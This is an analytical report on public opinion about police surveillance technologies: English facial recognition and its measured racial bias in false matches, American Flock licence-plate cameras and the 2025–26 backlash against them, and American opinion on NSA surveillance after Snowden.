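Respondents also knew little about the faults of the database search. Only 20% of the Home Office's respondents chose bias from a list of possible concerns, and 19% chose unreliability. According to The Record's *British officials seek to expand facial recognition tech use*, the Home Office released the bias results hours after it published the survey. Ignorance of the system's errors may therefore explain part of the 97%, though ignorance of the system itself cannot.

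Hardly anyone had seen live cameras either. Only 11% of those who knew that police used facial recognition had seen or heard of it in their own area. Of those 422 people, 29% mentioned police vans, or about 3% of the whole sample. So respondents' lower acceptance of live cameras cannot come mainly from noticing them in the street. They were reacting to a description, and it is easier to imagine walking past a van than having your face in a database.

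### Trust, offence and place

Support for facial recognition varied more with trust in the police than with the form of the technology. Among people who trusted the police completely, 81% supported it, compared with 72% of those who trusted them somewhat, 46% of those who did not trust them very much and 30% of those who did not trust them at all. This correlation does not show that building trust would raise support, since a general deference to authority could produce both.

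Respondents also most often accepted both live and retrospective searches for terrorism, murder and sexual violence, and less often for fraud or antisocial behaviour. The Home Office found only small differences between the two forms when people considered a particular offence. This suggests that part of the 22-point gap between them arose because only the retrospective scenario included a crime. The comparison is approximate because the offence question was a tick-list.

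Of those surveyed, 79% thought live cameras were always or usually acceptable in high-crime areas, compared with 36% for low-crime areas. The system is the same and equally visible in both settings, so the 43-point gap must come from the perceived threat or the expected benefit.

Support also varied by place. Most people accepted live cameras at airports (81%), riots (79%), train or bus stations (70%) and protests (64%). Support was 61% for shopping centres and high streets, where police often take their vans. It was only 38% for schools and 37% for residential streets, even though a camera outside a school is no easier to notice than one at an airport.

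The survey also roughly measured the chilling effect. Two-thirds said that live cameras would not affect whether they entered an area, but 17% would consider avoiding it or spending less time there, and 4% would avoid it completely. Another 8% would be more willing to go. People from ethnic minorities were more likely to say they would stay away. Respondents were predicting their own behaviour, and may walk past a real camera that they said they would avoid.

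### False matches in the national database

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test that established the bias. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and searched for them in a database of about 180,000 custody images. The database held equal numbers of images of Asian, black and white women and men.

When the volunteer's photograph was in the database, the software ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The problem arises when the person police are looking for is not there. Any result is then a mistake, and the laboratory measured how often it happens:

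false-match rate = searches that return anyone above the threshold ÷ all searches for people who are not in the database

The table gives the results in percentages at five thresholds, from strict to lax.

| | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct person found | 91.9 | 97.4 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| False match, all groups | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 13.1 | 32.6 |
| False match, white | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 11.6 |
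| False match, Asian | 0.0 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 18.6 | 43.7 |
| False match, black | 0.0 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 23.7 | 51.0 |
| False match, black women | 0.0 | 1.2 | 9.9 | 38.5 | 71.6 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people, but this ratio is unreliable because the white rate probably comes from a single false match. At 0.70 the ratio fell to about four, but half of all searches for black people who were not in the database returned someone else. The bias therefore affects more people at the lower threshold, even though the ratio is smaller.

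A false match harms the person the software wrongly suggests from the database, not the unknown person in the CCTV image, and the two usually belong to the same ethnic group. The laboratory estimated who would be ranked first in false matches at a threshold of 0.70 if searches followed the ethnic and gender mix of police arrests. Asian men would make up 27% of these people, compared with about 7% of those arrested. White men would make up 29%, compared with 69% of those arrested.

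The laboratory used clear photographs, so error rates may be higher for blurry CCTV. The real database is also about 90 times the size of the test one, so it probably contains many more lookalikes. Trained operators check the results before police act on them, but the laboratory did not test how many mistakes they catch. Their checks did not prevent the arrest of Alvi Choudhury, who said that the man in the footage was noticeably younger and shared only his curly hair.

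Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold for a possible match to reduce errors. The chiefs reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%.

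In the laboratory, moving from the laxest threshold to the strictest lost only about 8% of correct matches, whereas police lost three-quarters of their leads. Either many of the lost leads were false, or CCTV images score so much lower than good photographs that a strict threshold also removes many correct matches. Which explanation is right matters a great deal for anyone in the database, but the Home Office and the police chiefs would not say which threshold is in use.

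Wilding and Boffey reported in December 2025 that the Home Office had bought a replacement that showed no statistically significant bias in independent tests, and expected it to be working in 2026. In November 2026 the Home Office said forces would be able to adopt it from 2027.

### Live scans, alerts and arrests

Live cameras have a much better record. POST reports that the Metropolitan Police's cameras produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 10 were false, and led to 962 arrests. The force's false-positive rate of 0.0003%, or about one in 330,000, is a share of all the faces scanned, so it measures the average risk to a passer-by. About one in 200 alerts was false, which is the figure an officer needs when deciding whether to believe an alert.

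The number of scans per arrest varies widely. The table combines figures from the Home Office, Statewatch and South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Scans per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 2025 | Over 3.5 million | 1,010 | About 3,500 |
| Fixed cameras in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | Almost 0.5 million | 173 | About 2,900 |
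| Essex Police, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | 117 | About 18,800 |

Essex scanned more than five times as many faces as London for each arrest, so if every scan is equally intrusive, each arrest there involved much more intrusion. Differences in watchlists, locations or numbers of officers could explain the difference. Statewatch also reports 44 arrests from 1.7 million scans in London in early 2026, but this is hard to reconcile with the Croydon total.

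Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, reported that after six months of a British Transport Police trial at London railway stations, no alert had led to a confirmed match. The force said it had set a high threshold to avoid mistakes.

A facial recognition system that produces few false alerts can still treat people unequally. South West Londoner reports that the Metropolitan Police's cameras flag black Londoners disproportionately. The cause could be the software, the make-up of the watchlists or the police's choice of streets.

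### Which form does more harm

The records do not show whether live or retrospective facial recognition has done more harm. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports the Metropolitan Police's count of eight false identifications among about three million people, four of which led police to check the person. Shaun Thompson says police held him for 30 minutes. Retrospective facial recognition has fewer documented victims, but police held Choudhury for far longer.

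The laboratory results give reason to suspect that retrospective facial recognition does more harm in total, but they show only a risk of harm. Nobody has published a count of the people harmed. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025, two months before Choudhury's arrest. Wilding and Boffey suggest that thousands of people could have been misidentified in the half a million searches between 2018 and 2024, but they infer this from the number of searches.

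Police run enough searches for rare mistakes to matter. If one search in 1,000 led police to question the wrong person, 25,000 searches a month would produce about 25 such cases each month. To measure the real figure, forces would have to record what happened after each search, including whom they visited and later ruled out.

The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee local forces, concluded that police had been using the technology without adequate safeguards.

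Records are even poorer for operator-initiated scans, which officers make with phones. There are no published figures on how often the phones identify the wrong person. Big Brother Watch claims that non-white people in South Wales are almost four times as likely as white people to be scanned this way, but this claim is about whom officers choose to scan.

### Later polls

Organisations with different interests have paid for polls since the Home Office survey, including the ICO, which regulates the police's use of personal data. King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK* describes a June 2025 survey of over 2,000 adults, carried out with Liberty, a civil liberties group that campaigns on surveillance. POST says the survey's results were similar to the Home Office's, so a critic's involvement does not seem to have changed the results much.

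Ipsos produced *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* with the Daily Mail. Face Int, which sells facial verification and describes itself as "privacy-first", paid Opinium for a national poll that McDonald (2026) reported in *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught*. Jaffer reported the London results. *A safer city through technology?* (2026) presents a Public First poll that the Police Foundation, a think tank, released to support a speech by the head of the Metropolitan Police. *Public Voice Performance Overview* comes from MOPAC, the mayor's office that oversees the force.

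| Source | Date and respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | February 2025, 3,216 UK adults | Comfort with police using facial recognition | 63% comfortable, 18% uncomfortable |
| Ipsos | February 2026, 970 adults in England and Wales | Government funding for 40 live vans to find wanted criminals | 64% support, 17% oppose |
| McDonald | Reported May 2026, 2,000 British adults | Fear that errors could wrongly implicate them | 61% agree |
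| Jaffer | Reported August 2026, Londoners | Some police use of facial recognition | 70% support |
| The Police Foundation | June 2026, over 1,000 Londoners | Police using AI in general | 33% support, 40% oppose |
| MOPAC | Year to June 2026, Londoners | Live cameras to identify violent criminals | 77% support |

These results are more consistent than they seem. Support is high when people are asked about wanted or violent criminals, and worry is high when they are asked about mistakes. The same person can hold both views. In the Opinium poll, 57% thought live cameras were a step towards a surveillance state, while 54% agreed that people who had committed no crime should not worry about them, so at least 11% must have agreed with both. Opinion on police AI also changed when people were asked about specific tasks, such as linking crimes or identifying repeat offenders, and almost every use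 had at least 60% support.

Question format can affect survey results as much as wording. When the ICO asked people whether they agreed that the technology works less well for some groups, 49% did, while 20% had picked bias from the Home Office's list. A sponsor can therefore make the public appear worried or approving without asking anything false.

The ICO's comfort ratings were in nearly the same order as those in the Home Office survey: 77% for identifying suspects after an incident, 72% for live cameras at large events and 61% for operator-initiated scans. Focus group participants disliked operator-initiated scans because the scans gave individual officers too much discretion, which is a concern about trust and control. The ICO also found that 61% would accept not always knowing when police use the technology if that improved public safety.

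The Police Foundation's focus groups are further evidence against a simple link between visibility and unpopularity. The 36 participants were more comfortable with CCTV, number-plate cameras and drones, which they found familiar, than with live facial recognition, which they said they did not understand well.

### What changed as the cameras spread

The share of people who had heard at least a fair amount about police facial recognition rose from 25% in the Home Office survey in January 2025 to 52% in the Ipsos poll in February 2026. Support was 64% in both, while opposition rose from 11% to 17%. The Home Office asked about the technology as a whole and Ipsos asked about new vans, so the comparison is only suggestive, but greater awareness may have turned some undecided people into opponents without reducing support.

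MOPAC's tracker is better evidence of change because it repeats its questions. Interviewers question over 19,000 Londoners a year in their homes (MOPAC, 2026). Support for live cameras to identify violent criminals was 77% in the year to June 2026, down seven points from a year earlier. In late 2022, MOPAC reported 80% support on a similar question about serious criminals, so part of the recent fall may be a return from an unusually high point.

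The fall coincided with the spread of the cameras, the news of bias in the national database and reports of Choudhury's arrest. But trust in the Metropolitan Police also fell, from 74% to 70%. It dropped sharply after an October 2025 BBC Panorama programme, unrelated to the cameras, about the behaviour of officers at Charing Cross police station.

The loss of trust could explain a little over one point of the fall in support, according to a rough estimate based on the Home Office survey. Support for facial recognition was about 73% among people who trusted the police and 42% among those who did not. If four in every 100 Londoners moved from the first group to the second and changed their opinion accordingly, support would fall by 0.04 × 31 points. Worry about local crime also fell by four points, and a weaker sense of threat could lower support too, but probably not by seven points. Something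 else seems to have contributed, plausibly greater attention to the cameras or their mistakes.

Police ran fixed facial recognition cameras in Croydon for six months. If the cameras were alienating residents, trust in the police might have fallen faster there than across London. In the year to March 2026, it fell by one point in Croydon and by three across London. This is only a partial check, because the survey interviewed about 600 people in each borough and could miss a real change of a few points. People can also trust the police while disliking their cameras.

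Evidence from Wales also counts against the idea that visible cameras lose support. South Wales Police were early users of live cameras, and 40% of the ICO's Welsh respondents were very comfortable with them at large events, compared with 34% in England. The ICO suggests that experience may increase comfort, but people in Wales may already have been more favourable.

In November 2026 the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) cited the survey of 3,920 people, a consultation and discussions with under-represented groups as evidence for its planned legislation. The survey was nearly two years old by then, and support had fallen in London.

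## Licence-plate cameras in the United States

American police mounted licence-plate readers on roadside poles in view of any driver, but for years hardly anyone paid attention. By August 2026, people in dozens of states had painted over the cameras, stolen them or sawn them down. Public opinion of the cameras worsened in the same months that reporters were uncovering abuses of their records, so it is hard to tell whether people were reacting to the harm or to the attention the cameras were getting.

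### How the cameras and shared records work

A licence-plate reader photographs every passing vehicle and stores its plate number with the time and place. *What We Know*, a Pew Research Center analysis (Seets, 2026), dates the technology to mid-1970s Britain, where police wanted it for terrorism investigations. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017, is now the leading American supplier. The company counts over 120,000 cameras, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*.

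According to Cliffipedia's *Flock Safety*, a copy of Wikipedia's article from August 2025, Flock's cameras photograph the rear of each vehicle, and software reads the plate and picks out other features. The cameras send the results over the mobile phone network to Flock's servers, which log them in a searchable database and check each plate against an FBI database and state and local "hot lists" of stolen or wanted cars. If the servers find a match, they alert police at once.

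Flock's cameras also record a car's other features, which the company calls its "vehicle signature". BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* lists make, body type, colour and damage, and Truthout's *Resistance to Flock Cameras and Police Surveillance Is Exploding* adds roof racks and bumper stickers. Police can therefore look for a car without knowing its plate number.

Alerts cover only cars already on a list, but officers can search the records for any driver's car. The usual default has been to keep records for 30 days, so an officer can reconstruct where a car has been over several weeks. In most places the officer does not need a warrant.

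Each police force decides which others may search its records, and Flock encourages forces to share widely. EFF, a digital rights group, used public records requests to obtain logs of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. Agencies commonly searched thousands of networks across the country, even when they had no reason to think the car had left the region. A town with only a few cameras that shares its data may therefore be letting distant forces its council has never dealt with search records of its residents' movements.

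### Why few people noticed

The cameras are in plain sight, but Flock and its competitors do not publish their locations, so volunteers have had to map them. SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026) reports that one group, DeFlock, had found 133,607 plate readers by 20 August 2026, about 82% of them Flock's, and had probably missed some. *ALPR and AI Surveillance Transparency in the Bay Area* (Solis, Aminu and colleagues, 2026) reports that residents surveyed in the San Francisco Bay Area were more likely to notice CCTV, which often has signs, than plate readers.

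Drivers who notice a camera see only a box on a pole, and nobody tells them about the searches, which happen elsewhere. The equipment is visible, like the English van, but its most intrusive use is hidden, like the English database.

The network also grew through thousands of small purchases, few of which made national news. Flock first sold its cameras to homeowners' associations, and police departments later bought them one contract at a time, often with federal grants. In spring 2024 CLOSUP, a University of Michigan centre, asked local officials whose police already had plate readers whether the cameras had been worthwhile, taking account of any community opposition. Its *Assessment of investment in license plate readers* shows that 83% agreed that they had been and 1% disagreed.

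Some residents may have wanted the cameras. In October 2025 a blogger at Legally Sociable wondered why suburbs were objecting so little and suggested that they feared crime, according to the blog's later post *Opposition to Flock cameras and which communities will end up keeping them* (2026). But many people also didn't know about the cameras. Patrick Conant, who founded a transparency group in Asheville, North Carolina, told Truthout in 2026 that "a year ago, people really hadn't heard of Flock".

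### How the cameras became a national issue

The first widely reported scandal came in 2025, when the news site 404 Media revealed that a Texas sheriff's office had searched 83,000 cameras in several states for a woman suspected of ending her own pregnancy with medication, which Texas bans. The sheriff's office denied that this was why it had searched for her, and Flock dismissed the story as "clickbait". Documents later showed that the police had been pursuing her for the abortion after an allegedly abusive partner tried to press charges. Two members of Congress opened an investigation that year into searches connected with abortion and immigration.

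Immigration enforcement turned local unease about the cameras into campaigns against them. Michigan Public (2026) reported in February that residents of various cities were urging their leaders to drop the cameras because they feared that local records were helping federal agents to deport people. In Santa Cruz, California, councillor Susie O'Hara was already worried after learning that police were sharing plate data with the national network without city officials' knowledge. Common Dreams recounts that she became convinced after an immigration agent shot dead Renee Good, a US citizen, in Minneapolis in January 2026. Less than a week after the killing, the council voted to end its contract.

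A campaign project counted 82 cancelled Flock contracts between August 2021 and May 2026. The rate rose from less than one a month to almost eight in the last five months, when 39 contracts were cancelled.

News coverage of plate readers that summer focused on stalking by police officers. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that is suing two cities over plate readers, had already counted at least 16 officers who lost their jobs after using plate data to follow former partners or other romantic interests. In late July CNN reported on about two dozen officers who had resigned or been arrested, including one in Milwaukee who had looked up his partner 124 times. The Washington Post published its own investigation on 2 August.

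Dennison (2026), in *America is Split on DeFlocking Cameras*, measured the surge in posts about Flock for Infegy, a company that sells social media analysis. Of the posts Infegy collected over about a year, 36% came from July 2026. That month, Los Angeles police let their Flock contract lapse, two Republicans in Congress introduced or announced bills to cut funding, and videos of people destroying cameras spread online. Part of the surge came from the same news stories being republished many times.

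By late August, vandals had damaged Flock cameras in at least 36 states, according to Anderson's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026). In September the cameras became an issue in the midterm elections. PBS News' *Flock cameras become midterm campaign target* (2026) reported that candidates for governor in Wisconsin wanted to limit the cameras and those in Pennsylvania supported a ban.

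Counts of cancelled contracts differ because campaigners define them differently. In early August, Carter's *Flock sees controversial camera contracts canceled in 23 states* (2026) gave a total of roughly 98 since 2021. Later that month, the Institute for Justice's *New Database Tracking Cancelations of License Plate Reader Contracts* (2026) listed 137 local governments that had cancelled or declined to renew a contract since the start of 2025, including contracts with suppliers other than Flock. Even 137 is small compared with the more than 5,000 agencies that use Flock. Some cities also kept plate readers but changed supplier, as Denver did when it replaced Flock with Axon under stricter rules on sharing and keeping data.

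### The change in opinion

A YouGov survey of 20,000 Americans for the Washington Post in August 2026 found that 46% opposed Flock's cameras in their communities and 38% supported them. Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers* quotes a TechCrunch article that called this a reversal from the year before, when a majority had been in favour.

The reversal is plausible, but its size is unknown because the quoted article gives neither the figure nor the wording of the earlier question. YouGov asked 8,832 adults about plate readers on 4 September 2025, but two of the questions were about immigration. YouGov (2025) found people evenly divided, 42% to 42%, over immigration agents using plate data to track undocumented immigrants, while 40% supported and 45% opposed local governments sharing the data for immigration enforcement. These readings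 assume that the published figures follow YouGov's usual order, from strong support to strong opposition. Neither question matches the one from 2026, so comparing them would not show how general support has changed.

The 2026 question also named Flock, so some people who liked plate readers may have opposed the cameras because they had read about the company's scandals. YouGov would have had to ask the same question both times to measure the reversal properly.

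Other polls from 2026 got very different results. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, surveyed registered voters in September for *What the Flock?* (2026). CivicScience is a consumer polling company. 98.3 FM The Word's *Public aid or public worry?* describes a survey by Hanwha Vision, which sells security cameras. The table gives the percentages, with Navigator's calculated from its 23-point margin against the cameras and the 17% who were unsure.

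| Source | Respondents | Question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, in Slashdot | 20,000 people | Flock's cameras in their communities | 38 | 46 |
| Navigator Research | 1,000 registered voters, plus extra interviews with minorities | Police use of Flock cameras | 30 | 53 |
| CivicScience | US adults | Plate readers "such as Flock Safety" | 43 | 36 |
| Hanwha Vision, in 98.3 FM The Word | 1,000 US adults | Licence-plate readers | 78 | Not given |

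The camera maker's 78%, which looks like an outlier, includes 35% of respondents who supported plate readers only with strict rules and oversight. The other 43% supported them unconditionally, the same figure as in the CivicScience poll. In the other polls, people who wanted strict rules could have answered either way.

Another vendor, LVT, commissioned a Harris Poll of 2,089 adults in March 2026, before the summer's scandals. LVT reports that 78% felt safer in car parks with plate readers than in those without. Shoppers may welcome cameras watching their parked cars and still object to police keeping a record of their journeys. In the same poll, 87% wanted signs telling people about the cameras.

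Poll results are much more consistent on limits for plate readers. News 12 New Jersey's *Drivers in Wayne in on Rutgers-Eagleton Poll* (2026) reports that New Jersey residents were split over plate readers in October 2026, but 66% wanted police to delete the data after six months and 23% did not.

Opposition also crosses party lines. Navigator found that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans were concerned. Republicans who identify with Donald Trump's MAGA movement were the only group in which supporters outnumbered opponents, by 46% to 40%. Lago Vista, a Texas town that Trump won by 20 points in 2024, cancelled its camera contract by unanimous vote.

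### The National Policing Institute survey

The most detailed evidence comes from the National Policing Institute's *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers*. The institute, a research organisation that works with police, surveyed 1,435 American adults and released the results in September 2026. It found that 54.4% opposed police use of plate readers in their community, 34.6% supported it and 11% were undecided.

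Acceptance of the cameras varied widely with their purpose. While 88.3% accepted them for finding missing or abducted children, only 17.7% accepted them for monitoring protests. The cameras are equally visible in both cases, so visibility cannot explain the 70.6-point gap. In England, too, acceptance of live facial recognition depended heavily on what police would use it for.

A person can oppose the cameras in general and still want to keep them for some tasks. Police1's *Survey* (2026) reports that 54.4% of respondents opposed police use of the cameras but nearly 60% favoured keeping existing programmes, so at least one in eight must have done both. Some may think it wasteful to remove cameras that a town has already paid for, and others may expect better rules.

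Younger adults were much more likely than older adults to oppose the cameras. Opposition was 67.6% among people aged 25–34 and 40.6% among those aged 65 or older, the only age group in which supporters outnumbered opponents. Opinion differed more by age than by race, ethnicity or sex.

In an experiment relevant to salience, the institute also gave respondents accurate but one-sided messages about plate readers and measured their policy preferences. The messages shifted those preferences by only −4.4 and +3.0 percentage points. The institute concluded that better governance changes people's views but messaging does not.

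The first half of this conclusion is too strong. If the institute divided the sample into two or three equal groups, chance alone could produce differences of five or six points, so the experiment cannot distinguish a small effect from none. The two shifts are also 7.4 points apart, close to the eight-point lead that opponents had in the YouGov survey. One message is much less exposure than a summer of news coverage, and many respondents had probably already heard the arguments. In a Navigator survey that month, 61% of voters had heard about the use of Flock cameras, compared with 48% who had heard about coming cuts to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

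Respondents chose the safeguards that would most raise their confidence, and 41.8% picked independent external audits. When the institute asked how they would feel if their police department adopted the safeguards they had chosen, 57.5% said their support would increase and 2.9% said it would fall. These answers are people's predictions about themselves, whereas the message experiment measured actual differences between groups. People may overestimate how much a promised audit would reassure them, and someone whose support increased could still be opposed. Audits may matter for a system's legitimacy even if they do little to change opinion.

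Still, some opponents seem persuadable. Only 45.6% of respondents were supporters or undecided, so at least 12% of the whole sample must have been opponents who expected safeguards to make them more favourable.

In the National Policing Institute's *Police Leaders Are Building Their Own License Plate Reader Safeguards* (2026), leaders of 21 agencies said the backlash had changed how they would adopt every new technology. Flock announced in August that it would make misuse detection mandatory and cut the default data retention period to one week in some places. From January 2027, according to Dennison, officers will need a case number for every search.

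### Did opinion follow attention or harm?

Some of the harm came well before most of the attention. EFF's logs begin in December 2024. Navigator cites an August 2026 news report that cameras in Columbus, Ohio, had been part of the 2025 search for the Texas woman, so people there were still learning about it a year later. Internal police investigations uncovered only a few of the 16 stalking cases that the Institute for Justice counted, and most came to light because victims complained.

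But the risk was also growing. Officer.com's *Poll* describes an analysis that found outside agencies' searches that included Dallas's network rose more than 41% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, while searches by Dallas's own police continued at the same pace. The federal government was also stepping up deportations, and a record of someone's movements is more dangerous when more officials want to arrest that person. Cleveland had assured residents that safeguards would prevent immigration searches, yet journalists found 160 of them in about a month of its logs. People who turned against the cameras in early 2026 may have been responding sensibly to a real increase in risk.

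The surge in July is better evidence for attention. It followed reports of past misconduct, a lapsed contract, proposed laws, vandalism and a Supreme Court ruling on location data, none of which was a sudden rise in misuse. However, the news was largely about injuries to particular people, so the public learned about harm as well as noticing the cameras more. The surge therefore does not show that people react to cameras becoming more noticeable when they learn nothing new about harm.

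Santa Cruz complicates both explanations. The killing that convinced O'Hara did not involve a plate reader, but it changed her view of the government that might use the records. Social amplification of risk describes this kind of spread from one event to another. Her inference was still reasonable, because the city was already sharing its data.

People's stated concerns seem to be more about the collection of data, which the cameras have done since they were installed, than about its abuse. When Navigator asked voters to choose their top three concerns from eight, 33% chose the collection of information about people not suspected of a crime, 33% chose collection without consent, and 32% chose the government tracking where people go each day. Only about 24% chose stalking, despite a summer of news stories about it.

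Most likely, abuses attracted reporters, their reports made people aware of the cameras, and many of those people then objected to the tracking itself. Tim Burchett, a Republican congressman, told Merica (2026), in *The bipartisan rise of Flock cameras as a political issue*, that "people are seeing these things all of a sudden everywhere". On this account, awareness of the cameras mattered a great deal, but much of that awareness resulted from actual harm. The evidence is only suggestive, because people often misjudge what changed their minds.

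### Recorded harm and solved crimes

The Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026) reports more than 140 examples of misuse, including stalking, wrongful stops and detentions, and uses unrelated to law enforcement. That is about one for every 86,000 of EFF's 12 million searches, but this ratio is not an abuse rate, because the two counts cover different periods and nobody has checked most searches for misuse. Officers can also hide misuse, such as looking up a former partner, by entering a false reason. EFF's later analysis found that police were searching plate records well beyond specific criminal investigations, for example to check where schoolchildren live.

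Alerts from the cameras are often wrong. Anderson cites a 2024 analysis by a California police department, which found that Flock had misread the plate in 71% of its alerts. A Los Angeles city audit found that only about a third of hot-list matches were accurate. By comparison, about one in 200 of the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition alerts was false. An officer can catch a misread plate by looking at the photograph, so most false alerts need not lead to a wrongful stop. However, the photograph won't show whether the hot list is out of date.

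Some people may also change or cancel trips because of the cameras. In the National Policing Institute survey, 11.6% said that worry about plate readers had influenced their choice of route, or whether they made a trip at all, during the previous year. These respondents were reporting what they had done, so their answers are better evidence of a chilling effect than those in the English survey, in which people predicted their own behaviour. The answers still rely on memory, and opponents of the cameras may be more likely to report such an effect.

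Flock says its cameras aided about a million police investigations in 2025 and helped find about 10,000 missing people. Aiding an investigation can mean as little as supplying a lead that police would have found anyway. The American Civil Liberties Union estimates that Flock's cameras make more than 20 billion scans a month, which would mean roughly 240,000 scans for each investigation aided. London's live facial recognition cameras scan about 3,500 faces per arrest, although an arrest is a much stricter measure of success than aiding an investigation.

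It is less clear whether the cameras prevent crime. Anderson reports a preliminary study suggesting that they can deter car theft. In September 2026 the Institute for Justice, which is hardly neutral, argued in an article that the evidence on whether they reduce crime was still inconclusive.

Removing cameras can cause harms that are equally hard to count. Austin, Texas, ended its Flock contract in June 2025. In May 2026 its Democratic mayor, Kirk Watson, said the technology could have helped police catch three suspects in a citywide shooting spree sooner.

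## Disclosure of hidden surveillance in the United States and China

Americans learned about the licence-plate camera network and its abuses from the same news stories, in a year when police were also using it more. The disclosure of a secret programme is a better test of whether acceptance changes when a system becomes more noticeable, because a leak changes what people know while the programme and the harm it does stay the same, at least at first. But real leaks usually come with accusations of wrongdoing, so experiments provide the most precise evidence.

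### What Edward Snowden revealed

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. *Americans' Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden* (Shelton, Rainie and Madden, 2015) describes the main revelations. Every day, American phone companies had to give the agency records of their customers' calls, known as metadata, which showed who called whom, when and for how long. Under a programme called PRISM, technology companies had to share data about foreigners, and the agency could collect Americans' data "incidentally" in the process. The agency could also tap the fibre-optic cables that carry internet traffic.

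Phone users could not have noticed this. Officials said the phone records were crucial to national security, but an independent panel appointed by the White House suggested that bulk surveillance had not helped to prevent any attack in the United States. Few cases of harm to individuals were recorded. In September 2013 the NSA's inspector general told a senator of 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused the agency's powers, in several cases to spy on their partners.

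### American opinion before and after

The closest baseline from before the leaks comes from older survey questions about similar ideas. Pew Research Center's *Majority Views NSA Phone Tracking as Acceptable Anti-terror Tactic* (2013) describes a survey of 1,004 adults in the first days of the leaks. Of these, 56% thought the tracking of phone records was acceptable and 41% did not. When asked whether the government should be able to monitor everyone's email to prevent terrorism, 45% said yes, the same share as in July 2002, while the share saying no had risen from 47% to 52%. About half the public was paying little or no attention to the story.

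Public support for the US government's collection of phone and internet data did not fall immediately after people learned of the programme. Approval was 48% in June 2013 and 50% in July, according to Pew Research Center's *Few See Adequate Limits on NSA Surveillance Program*. By January 2014 it was 40%, with 53% opposed, according to Pew Research Center's *Obama's NSA Speech Has Little Impact on Skeptical Public* (2014). Six months of further revelations may have caused the fall, but they included new details about what the agency did and how loosely it was supervised, so it is unclear whether people were reacting to the surveillance or to the way the agency ran it.

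The January survey's interviews ran for five days, and Barack Obama announced limits on the programme on the third. Approval was no different before and after the speech, and half of those surveyed had heard nothing about the changes.

Pew has also asked, for much longer, whether anti-terrorism policies have gone too far in restricting civil liberties or not far enough to protect the country. The table combines percentages from Pew Research Center (2013) and a later Pew Research Center survey.

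| Date | Too far | Not far enough |
|---|---|---|
| August 2006 | 26 | 55 |
| November 2009 | 36 | 40 |
| January 2010 | 27 | 58 |
| October 2010 | 32 | 47 |
| July 2013 | 47 | 35 |
| December 2015 | 28 | 56 |

Concern about civil liberties was 15 points higher in July 2013 than in October 2010. Some of that rise may predate Snowden's disclosures, since nobody asked the question in between. The rise had disappeared by December 2015, after the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino. In the December 2015 survey, 29% named terrorism, national security or the Islamic State group as the country's most important problem, compared with 4% a year earlier. Opinion had swung similarly in January 2010, weeks after a man tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit.

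Fear is the obvious explanation for the reversal in 2015, but reform may also have contributed. That June, Congress passed a law to end the bulk collection of phone records, which gave people a good reason to stop saying that policies went too far. Reform is less likely to explain the 21-point rise in the share who thought policies did not go far enough.

Party loyalty affected opinion more than the leaks did. In January 2006, under George W. Bush, 75% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats accepted the NSA's listening to suspects' calls without court approval. In June 2013, under Obama, 52% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats accepted the phone-records programme. Some people may have been consistent, because the programmes differed. A Democrat could have objected in 2006 to the lack of court approval, and a Republican could have objected in 2013 to the tracking of people whom nobody suspected.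 But such principles could explain the shifts in both parties only if they divided very closely along party lines.

Question wording also affected support. In July 2013 Pew Research Center ran a factorial survey experiment on 2,002 adults, varying whether a description of the surveillance mentioned courts, whether it mentioned terrorism, and whether the surveillance covered calls or emails, and their content or only metadata. Slate's *How to Get More People to Approve of the NSA's Data Snooping* (2013) reports that mentioning court approval raised support by 12 points and mentioning terrorism raised it by 9. With about 1,000 people in each group being compared, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than five points.

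In the same week, 56% told Pew the phone tracking was acceptable, but Gallup found 37% in favour and 53% against, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Republicans oppose, Democrats support NSA surveillance, poll says* (2013). Gallup's question also covered internet communications, while Pew's mentioned secret court orders. The 19-point gap between the polls is almost twice the fall in approval over the next six months, so a single poll cannot show how a disclosure changed opinion.

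### The awareness hypothesis

Snowden hoped that people would oppose the surveillance once they knew about it. In *Testing Snowden's Hypothesis*, Valentino, Neuner and colleagues (2020) tested whether awareness was enough to produce opposition. They suspected that most Americans expected the government to watch members of other groups rather than them personally. If so, opposition would depend less on what people knew than on whether they cared about those groups.

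A nationally representative survey found that people knew more about government surveillance than many assume, but those who knew more were hardly more likely to oppose it. Personal interests made little difference either. People's empathy for vulnerable groups other than their own strongly predicted opposition, even after controlling for many other factors. In two experiments, empathy for other groups also increased opposition, but information about actual surveillance practices did not.

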